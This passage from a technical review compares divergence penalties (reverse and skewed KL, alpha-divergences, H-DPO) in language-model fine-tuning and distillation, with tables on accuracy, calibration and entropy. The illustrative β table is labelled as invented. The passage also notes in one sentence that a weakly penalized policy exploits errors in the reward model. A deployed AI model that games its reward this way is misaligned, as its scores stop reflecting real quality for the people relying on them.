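| Model and penalty | MATH, pass@4 (%) | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
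|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 41.0 | 48.9 | 0.102 |
| 3B, no penalty | 61.0 | 35.0 | 0.210 |
| 3B, reverse KL | 51.0 | 48.0 | 0.125 |
| 3B, skewed reverse KL | 60.0 | 46.5 | 0.132 |
| 7B, before training | 49.8 | 56.4 | 0.089 |
| 7B, no penalty | 72.4 | 41.2 | 0.145 |
| 7B, reverse KL | 60.2 | 57.6 | 0.095 |
| 7B, skewed reverse KL | 69.9 | 55.7 | 0.086 |

In the smaller model, training with the skewed penalty kept 19 of the 20 points that unpenalized training added on MATH, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 2.4 points rather than the 13.9 lost without the penalty. The pattern was the same with DAPO and GSPO at both model sizes, and on a test of whether models respond that a question has no known answer.

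Li and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to how GRPO assigns credit. An answer's reward applies equally to all its tokens, so a correct final answer reinforces any faulty steps that led to it, and an incorrect one penalizes sound steps. A KL penalty counteracts this because it varies from token to token. Separately, they trained the 3-billion-parameter model without a penalty, and its calibration error rose to 0.242 when they used only incorrect answers and to 0.19 when they used only correct ones.

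They then varied the skew weight in the smaller model while keeping β at 0.04:

| Skew weight s | Local strength, (1 − s)² | MATH, pass@4 (%) | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reverse KL) | 1 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 56.2 | 47.2 | 0.128 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 60.0 | 46.5 | 0.132 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 59.2 | 45.8 | 0.138 |

Accuracy on MATH peaks at s = 0.8, while factual accuracy and calibration get slightly worse at every step. The second column, which follows from the formula for the penalty's curvature, gives another reason for the trend. At s = 0.8, the penalty on small changes is 25 times weaker than under ordinary reverse KL, equivalent to lowering β from 0.04 to 0.0016. A run with reverse KL and β = 0.0016 would show how much of the gain comes from the weaker penalty alone.

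A 25-fold reduction in β would probably not explain all the effects of the skewed penalty, because skewed KL and ordinary reverse KL differ for large changes. With s = 0.8, the slope of the skewed penalty rises by at most 0.023 as the policy makes a token more common, so the penalty barely discourages increases. If the policy makes a token a hundred times rarer, the slope falls by 2.3, compared with 4.6 for ordinary reverse KL and 0.18 for reverse KL with β reduced 25-fold to match the skewed penalty's local strength. The skewed penalty thus keeps about half the original resistance to severe drops, roughly twelve times as much as the locally matched reverse KL.

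Calibration and diversity are separate properties, however. A model that always gives the same correct answer is perfectly calibrated but has no diversity, while one that solves problems in many ways may still be overconfident about facts. Pass@4 does not separate the two sides of the trade-off either, since accuracy and variety both raise the score at such a small k. The closest measure of diversity in the CARE-RFT experiments is the average entropy of the next-token distribution. By that measure, skewing reverse KL reduced variety, since entropy stayed highest with ordinary reverse KL, was lower with the skewed version, and fell to nearly zero without a penalty.

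### What distillation shows about entropy

Distillation needs no reward, since the student only has to match the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman use it to study how the divergence affects entropy. Their main theorem concerns forward KL and any network, including language models, whose last layer is linear and is followed by a softmax that turns its outputs (logits) into probabilities.

Suppose that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights reduces the loss. Scaling all the weights of the last layer by a common factor is one such change, so its effect on the loss must be zero to first order. This means that, on average over contexts,

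Σ ( π − teacher ) · logit = 0

A logit is log π plus a constant for the context, and the constant cancels because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The averages of Σ π log π and Σ teacher · log π are therefore equal, so the student's entropy equals its cross-entropy with the teacher. Splitting the cross-entropy into its usual two parts gives

entropy(π) = entropy(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ π)

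Forward KL thus leaves the student with more entropy than its teacher, by exactly the remaining mismatch between them. Ordinary next-token training minimizes forward KL with the unknown distribution behind the data as the teacher, so the theorem predicts that a model's entropy equals its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed this for OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of open models. In OLMo 2, it held after both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, when measured on the data each model had most recently been trained on.

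By this identity, when a student trained with forward KL has higher entropy than its teacher, the excess comes from the student's failure to match the teacher. Higher entropy is therefore not evidence that the student has preserved more of the teacher's variety. Zucchet and Linderman interpret the excess as probability leaking onto text outside the data. In the Lean results, for example, the α-DPG policy trained with forward KL still wrote incorrect proofs 38% of the time, although its target contained none.

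Reverse KL has no corresponding guarantee. In a toy model of next-token prediction, it usually gave the student less entropy than the teacher. But when there were too many contexts for the student to fit, or the teacher spread its probability very widely, reverse KL raised entropy as well. This is because reverse KL equals the student's cross-entropy under the teacher's probabilities minus the student's own entropy. With a nearly uniform teacher, the cross-entropy hardly depends on the student, so training mostly increases the student's entropy. In this limit, the generalized Jensen–Shannon family becomes equivalent to forward KL.

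In a larger test, a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters was trained to imitate three bigger Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. With all three teachers, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. The source of the training text had an effect two to three times smaller, with the student's own text giving slightly higher entropy than the teacher's. Researchers often combine reverse KL with text from the student, and these results suggest that the low entropy of that combination comes from the divergence rather than the text.

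Zucchet and Linderman varied λ, the policy's share of the mixture, while training Olmo 3 7B Instruct by self-distillation on multiple-choice chemistry questions. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given feedback on how to solve the task. The feedback makes the teacher more certain, and the student learns to be more certain too. Because later teachers are built from the student, the loss of entropy can compound. Entropy fell smoothly as λ went from 1 (forward KL) to 0 (reverse KL), and it collapsed at reverse KL.

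In longer runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, much of the change occurred between λ = 0.75 and 1 (0.25 and 0 on the paper's scale). Entropy collapsed under reverse KL, and also at the default λ = 0.5 when the teacher was always the current student. It stayed stable when the teacher was a slowly moving average of past students. When entropy did not collapse, accuracy differed by only a few percentage points between settings.

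Each curve comes from a single training run, so the small differences in accuracy are uncertain. The effect of KL direction on entropy is more reliable because it appeared with every teacher and both sources of text. None of these experiments establishes how many correct answers or methods a student retains. Pass@k or a measure of meaning would show this more directly.

### Comparing the alpha, skew and Jensen–Shannon sweeps

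The three sweeps vary different things and measure different outcomes:

| Sweep | Role of the divergence | Other changes along the sweep | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-DPG | distance to a fixed target | how often the cap applies | pass@1, pass@256, variety of premises |
| CARE-RFT | penalty alongside a reward | local strength falls by up to 100 times | pass@4, factual accuracy, calibration, entropy |
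| Zucchet and Linderman | distance to a teacher that changes with the student | scale of the loss, which the optimizer largely cancels | entropy, accuracy |

Only the α-DPG sweep measures precision and coverage separately while keeping the target fixed. At least on these Lean problems, changing the shape of the distance can shift a model between precision and coverage. The skew sweep shows that a more lenient penalty can recover most of the accuracy lost to reverse KL with little loss of calibration, but it does not separate the effect of leniency from that of shape.

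Conclusions about α also do not carry over to the skew weight. At s = 0.8, skewed reverse KL has an effective α of 1.6 for small changes, which is beyond forward KL. A larger α gave more varied proofs in α-DPG, but the larger skew in CARE-RFT gave less entropy than reverse KL. The skewed divergence barely penalizes making rewarded tokens more common, so the policy can concentrate on them. In α-DPG, by contrast, a correct proof that the policy already overproduces loses its pseudo-reward as α rises.

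## Choosing and scheduling the parameter

The effect of α depends on the penalty coefficient β, the sampling temperature and the loss. If an experiment fixes all three and varies only α, the value that performs best may do worse than another value at almost all other settings.

### A fair comparison

Each value of α needs its own sweep over β. Here is an invented example, in which a trusted judge scores the answers and counts how many of ten samples differ in substance:

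| β (all figures invented) | Reverse KL, reward | Reverse KL, distinct answers | α = 1/2, reward | α = 1/2, distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.58 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 3.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 5.2 | 0.64 | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 7.0 | 0.60 | 6.2 |

At β = 0.02, α = 1/2 gives more reward and more variety than reverse KL. In this example, β = 0.02 is too weak for reverse KL, so the policy exploits errors in the reward model and the judge's score drops. But for every α = 1/2 model in the table, some reverse KL model does better on both measures.

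*f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) rescales every divergence to a curvature of 1 at u = 1, which gives the sweeps a common starting point. This equalizes the penalties only for small changes, so the final comparison should be between models with the same reward or between whole frontiers.

Reward and diversity should also be measured on the same samples, unlike accuracy and diversity in the f-DPO experiments. Sampling each model at several temperatures gives a curve of diversity against reward, so one can compare the models' diversity at equal reward.

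Repeated runs matter because the gains are often small. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, trained each model with three random seeds. Their best setting on GSM8K scored 28.8, against 26.4 for DPO. If the published ± figures are standard deviations between runs, that gap is 1.4 standard errors, while a smaller gap of 1.9 points on HumanEval, a coding test, is more than five standard errors because scores there varied little between runs.

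### What should affect the choice

| Consideration | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users see one answer per prompt | lower α | direct, from the α-DPG frontier on Lean proofs |
| A checker picks from many samples | higher α | direct, from the same frontier, but the gains in coverage are small |
| Many preference labels are wrong | lower α, if the divergence is a distance to a target | direct, from image models |
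| The reward model overrates rare answers | lower α, if the divergence is a penalty | calculated examples |
| The reward model underrates common answers | higher α, if the divergence is a penalty and β is small | calculated examples |
| Gradients are noisy | lower α | instability in α-DPG without its cap, plus calculation |

The two rows on reward errors give opposite guidance on α because a larger α lowers the penalty for adding new answers and raises the penalty for dropping old ones. Choosing α therefore requires knowing which answers the reward model misjudges, not just that it is unreliable.

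Wang argues that gradients are noisier at larger α because the weights (target/policy)^α spread further apart. The argument is heuristic because Wang assumes that the rest of the gradient has a similar size for every sample and leaves out the leading factor of 1/α.

The claim holds in a case that we can work out exactly. Let the target and the policy be normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart, draw samples from the policy, and subtract 1 from each weight to reduce the noise. The standard deviation of a one-sample gradient, divided by the true gradient, is then:

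| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise relative to signal | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 15 |

Forward KL needs about 76 times as many samples as reverse KL for the same relative precision, while α = 0.25 needs almost no extra samples. If the means are only 0.5 apart, the figures at the two ends of the α range are 1.4 and 1.8. A large α is therefore noisiest when the policy is far from its target. This is a drawback for schedules that begin with a large α, because the policy is furthest from its target at the start.

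### Wang's guarded schedule

Wang accepts the extra noise to get better coverage. A policy that starts near reverse KL may settle on a mediocre kind of answer before finding a better one, so APO starts at α = 0.9 and lowers α only when the policy is both confident and improving.

In the experiments, APO's target distribution covers eight answers per problem, with rewards standardized within the group. The policy's own distribution over these answers comes from the log ratios log(π/π_old), where π_old is the copy of the policy that wrote the answers. Two signals between 0 and 1 then set α:

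c = 1 − (entropy of the policy's distribution over the eight answers) / log 8

p = max( 0, tanh( (average reward − baseline) / scale ) )

α = 0.9 − 0.55 · c · p

The confidence c is high when the policy favours a few of the eight answers, and p is above zero only when the reward exceeds the baseline, a running average of past rewards. Because the rule multiplies c and p, a policy that is confident but no longer improving goes back towards α = 0.9. Adding them would push such a policy further towards reverse KL, even if the answers it favours are wrong. Each step moves α a tenth of the way to its new value to smooth out jumps.

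With both signals at their maximum, α reaches 0.35. Wang recommends a floor between 0.3 and 0.4 for problems with correct-or-incorrect rewards, after finding that lower values made entropy collapse without clearly increasing reward. This floor is specific to the method, since α-DPG achieved its highest single-attempt accuracy at α = 0.005, though with a narrower range of proofs.

In the published algorithm, however, the rule cannot lower α. The method copies the policy into π_old after every update, so the two are identical when it computes c. All the log ratios are then zero, each answer gets a probability of 1/8, the entropy is log 8, and c is 0. The schedule can lower α only if the policy makes several updates on the same answers or π_old lags behind.

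Even then, α would move little during steady progress. If the average reward rises by 0.001 per step, the baseline trails it by about 0.01. At the initial scale of 0.5, p is 0.02, and α would fall from 0.9 to 0.89 if the policy were fully confident.

Wang compared the schedule with four other methods on Qwen3-1.7B, using mid-level competition mathematics problems. The four were a fixed α of 0.6, a second adaptive rule, the forward KL method that APO extends, and GSPO, a variant of GRPO. The paper's abstract names GRPO itself as a baseline, but it is not among the methods tested. All five methods ended with similar average rewards, between about 0.6 and 0.7, and Wang concludes that the choice of divergence had little effect on this task. The paper does not report the values α took, any measure of diversity, or repeated runs.

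There is also a mathematical reason to expect similar results. When the eight answers are freshly sampled and each is graded right or wrong, all the correct ones have the same weight, and so do all the incorrect ones. Changing α then changes only the size of a problem's update, not its direction. At α = 0.9, a problem with one correct answer in eight gets 1.5 times the total upward push of a problem with four correct answers. At α = 0.35, it gets 0.9 times as much. In this setting, α controls how much hard problems count but does not help balance different correct methods.

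The second adaptive rule sets α to give a target effective sample size of 4. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, which equals 8 when all eight answers have equal weight and falls towards 1 when one dominates. With one correct answer in eight, the target requires α ≈ 0.58, which is close to the fixed setting of 0.6 and is another reason the curves might look alike.

### Annealing α in f-Trajectory Balance

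Fawkes and Hartford change α during training without any gate. Their loss depends on Δ = log π − log target, the log ratio of policy to target for each sample. On the f-DPO scale it is

L(Δ) = ( e^(−αΔ) + αΔ − 1 ) / α²

As α approaches 0, the loss L tends to Δ²/2, the "trajectory balance" loss commonly used for GFlowNets, which are models trained to build objects step by step and produce each one with probability proportional to its reward. If the samples come from the current policy, the average gradient of L equals the gradient of the alpha-divergence to the target. This equality fails if the samples come from elsewhere, but a policy that matches the target exactly still minimizes the loss, provided the samples cover everything the target can produce.

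The slope of the loss, (1 − e^(−αΔ))/α, gives the push on each object. The table uses the two ends of their annealing schedule and trajectory balance in between. (In the paper's reversed convention, the three values are 0.75, 1 and 1.2.)

| Object | α = 0.25 | α = 0 | α = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times too rare | 36 up | 9.2 up | 4.2 up |
| 10,000 times too common | 3.6 down | 9.2 down | 26.5 down |

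Early in the schedule, the objective strongly pushes the model to cover what it is missing. By the end, this push is weak, and the objective mostly corrects what the model overproduces. The final parameter value lies outside the range between forward and reverse KL, on the reverse-KL side.

The main test of annealing used SynFlowNet, a GFlowNet restricted to molecules that chemists could synthesize. It had three reward functions, one predicting how well a molecule binds to an enzyme and two predicting its activity against other proteins. Fawkes and Hartford trained five seeds for each combination of α and inverse temperature, which sets how sharply the target favours high rewards.

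A constant α of 0.25 gave more diverse molecules than trajectory balance, while −0.2 collapsed onto a few high-reward ones. Annealing α from 0.25 to −0.2 produced a larger share of high-reward molecules than trajectory balance in five of six comparisons, and the molecules were also more diverse in a range of settings.

This is better evidence for a schedule than the APO experiment, because it covers several target sharpnesses, repeats each run and measures diversity. But the results appear only as plots, and Fawkes and Hartford do not state how fast α changed or what curve it followed. A useful control would hold α constant and gradually sharpen the target, since that also moves training from coverage to exploitation.

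Annealing also helped in a smaller image experiment, where the task was to make a diffusion model of handwritten digits produce only even or only odd digits. Trajectory balance oversampled 0s and 6s among the even digits. The annealed loss gave the best trade-off between producing the right digits and staying close to the original model.

Fawkes and Hartford report only constant settings for language models. They trained four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using answers from a policy 50 steps out of date. The forward KL, reverse KL and chi-squared versions showed the familiar trade-off between entropy and reward.

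These names are nominal because the method multiplies Δ by β inside the loss to avoid numerical overflow at β = 0.001, which has the same effect as multiplying α by β. "Forward KL" therefore becomes α = 0.001, and chi-squared becomes α = −0.001. The setting still matters because the log ratios to the target can be as large as 1,000 at this β. But if rewards are 0 or 1, the effect of α again depends mainly on the problem's difficulty. Compared with reverse KL, the forward KL version multiplies the update by about 1.7 for problems the model almost never solves and by about 0.63 for problems it almost always solves. The chi-squared version reduces the update for the first group and increases it for the second.

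### Separating the path from the endpoint

Schedules can also help explain whether a policy loses diversity because of the solution the loss ultimately favours or because of the path training takes. Suppose one run minimizes the α-divergence from a fixed target at α = 0.05 throughout, while another starts at α = 0.75 and then switches to 0.05, with both training for a long time at the final value. If they end up equally diverse, the final loss and the limits of the network explain the result. If the second run stays more diverse without losing accuracy, the training path also affects diversity.

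Switching α from 0.05 to 0.75 tests whether lost diversity comes back. A policy that trains only on its own samples cannot relearn an answer it never produces, however large α is. If diversity returns only when training includes stored answers from the reference model, the network could represent those answers all along, and the problem was that the policy had stopped sampling them. The f-Trajectory Balance loss suits this test because it can use samples from any source.

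The learning rate should not decay to near zero before the last phase, or the policy will keep its earlier variety only because it has stopped changing. When the divergence is a penalty, the two runs also need the same final β.

The molecule experiments suggest that how α reaches its final value matters. Training at α = −0.2 from the start led to collapse, but annealing to the same value did not. The annealed models spent less time near −0.2, though, so the schedule may only have delayed the collapse.

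### Other ways to control diversity

One should tune β before adding α to a penalty. In the earlier three-answer example, changing β reversed which direction of KL gave more reward. But neither parameter can equalize the probabilities of two correct answers with equal rewards.

Changing the sampling temperature takes even less compute, and in the f-DPO experiments it affected the variety of wording more than the choice of divergence did. But varied wording may not mean better coverage, as Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. They distinguish precision, the share of generated text that is plausible under a reference distribution, from recall, the share of the reference distribution that the generated text covers.

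At most points in a text, only a few tokens are acceptable, and a high temperature shifts probability to the others. Suppose 20 tokens out of 100,000 are acceptable at each step and share 99.9% of the probability equally. The chance that 50 tokens in a row are all acceptable is 95% at a temperature of 1, 52% at 1.2 and 2% at 1.4. In the experiments of Verine and colleagues, recall improved slightly or not at all as the temperature rose, and then fell.

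They propose training for recall and then lowering the temperature to regain precision. One of their losses weights each training token by its current probability to the power 1 − α, where α = 1 is ordinary likelihood training. At α = 1.4, which is beyond forward KL, a token with 1% probability counts 6.3 times as much as it would at α = 1. The results for a 1-billion-parameter model trained to write stories were:

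| Loss | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| α = 1 (ordinary likelihood) | 81.4 | 8.9 |
| α = 1.4 | 54.2 | 11.9 |
| λ-PR, a loss designed for a chosen point on the precision–recall curve | 81.3 | 12.6 |

Raising α improved recall but greatly reduced precision, while the λ-PR loss improved recall more and barely reduced precision. When the temperature was tuned, the coverage-oriented losses often reached a better trade-off than likelihood training, though Verine and colleagues found them less stable in practice. These results come from supervised training, so they are stronger evidence for changing the loss in general than for using any particular α in preference optimization.

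H-DPO, the method of Omura and colleagues, controls entropy directly. It multiplies the entropy term in reverse KL by a coefficient, which the paper calls α and which is h below to avoid confusion. In the DPO loss, the policy's log-probabilities then get the factor hβ and the reference model's keep β. The best policy becomes proportional to

ref(y|x)^(1/h) · exp( r(x, y) / (hβ) )

This is DPO's optimal policy raised to the power 1/h, so at the exact optimum h acts as a sampling temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time and generally gives a different distribution. Unlike α and β, h changes the relative probabilities of equally good answers. If the reference model makes one such answer 15 times as likely as another, the ratio at the optimum is 30 to 1 for h = 0.8 and 9.6 to 1 for h = 1.2.

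Omura and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, with these results:

| h | GSM8K | HumanEval | Entropy at temperature 1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | – | – | 1.718 | 0.690 |
| 1.1 | – | – | 1.483 | 0.652 |
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 1.323 | 0.633 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 1.223 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 1.113 | 0.590 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 0.977 | 0.574 |

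Models with a smaller h produce less diverse samples at a temperature of 1, but more diverse samples when models are compared at equal quality. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, models with a smaller h tolerated higher temperatures, and their samples had more entropy at the same score.

The best h also depended on the task. On GSM8K, values below 1 generally gave better pass@k than DPO. On HumanEval, h = 1.1 was better with more than 100 samples. Omura and colleagues attribute the difference to coding problems having many valid solutions, whereas a mathematics problem has one answer. They suggest training with DPO first and then varying the temperature. If lowering it helps, h should be below 1, and if lowering it hurts, h should be above 1. The same test could suggest a direction for α, although they tried it only for h.

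### A larger α does not rescue a common exploration bonus

Some systems alternate between training and collecting new comparisons of the policy's own answers. Developers can add an exploration bonus to widen the search. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) analyses a common version, which trains the reward model both to fit the comparisons and to maximize the best achievable penalized reward. This is meant to give untested answers optimistic reward estimates.

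This bonus provably leaves the resulting policies unchanged under a reverse KL penalty. With the rest of the alpha class up to forward KL, it discourages exploration by favouring answers the reference model already produces often.

The alpha-divergence formulas show why. Writing the reward as β·f′(u) + c turns the bonus into c plus β times the average of u·f′(u) − f(u) under the reference model. For the alpha generator, that average is exactly

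−α · D_α(π, ref)

The supposed bonus is therefore an extra penalty for diverging from the reference model, and its coefficient is proportional to α.

This argument leaves the constant c free because comparisons cannot determine it. If a method requires the average reward under the reference model to be zero, c depends on the policy. Under reverse KL, the bonus then becomes β · KL(ref ‖ π), which does reward moving away from the reference model. The failure therefore depends on both the divergence and how the method sets c.

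Li and colleagues correct the bonus by adding a reward term that depends on the reference model's probability for the answer. They report that under several divergences the corrected versions generally beat repeated rounds of f-DPO without a bonus, and that the policy sampled more answers that were rare under the reference model.
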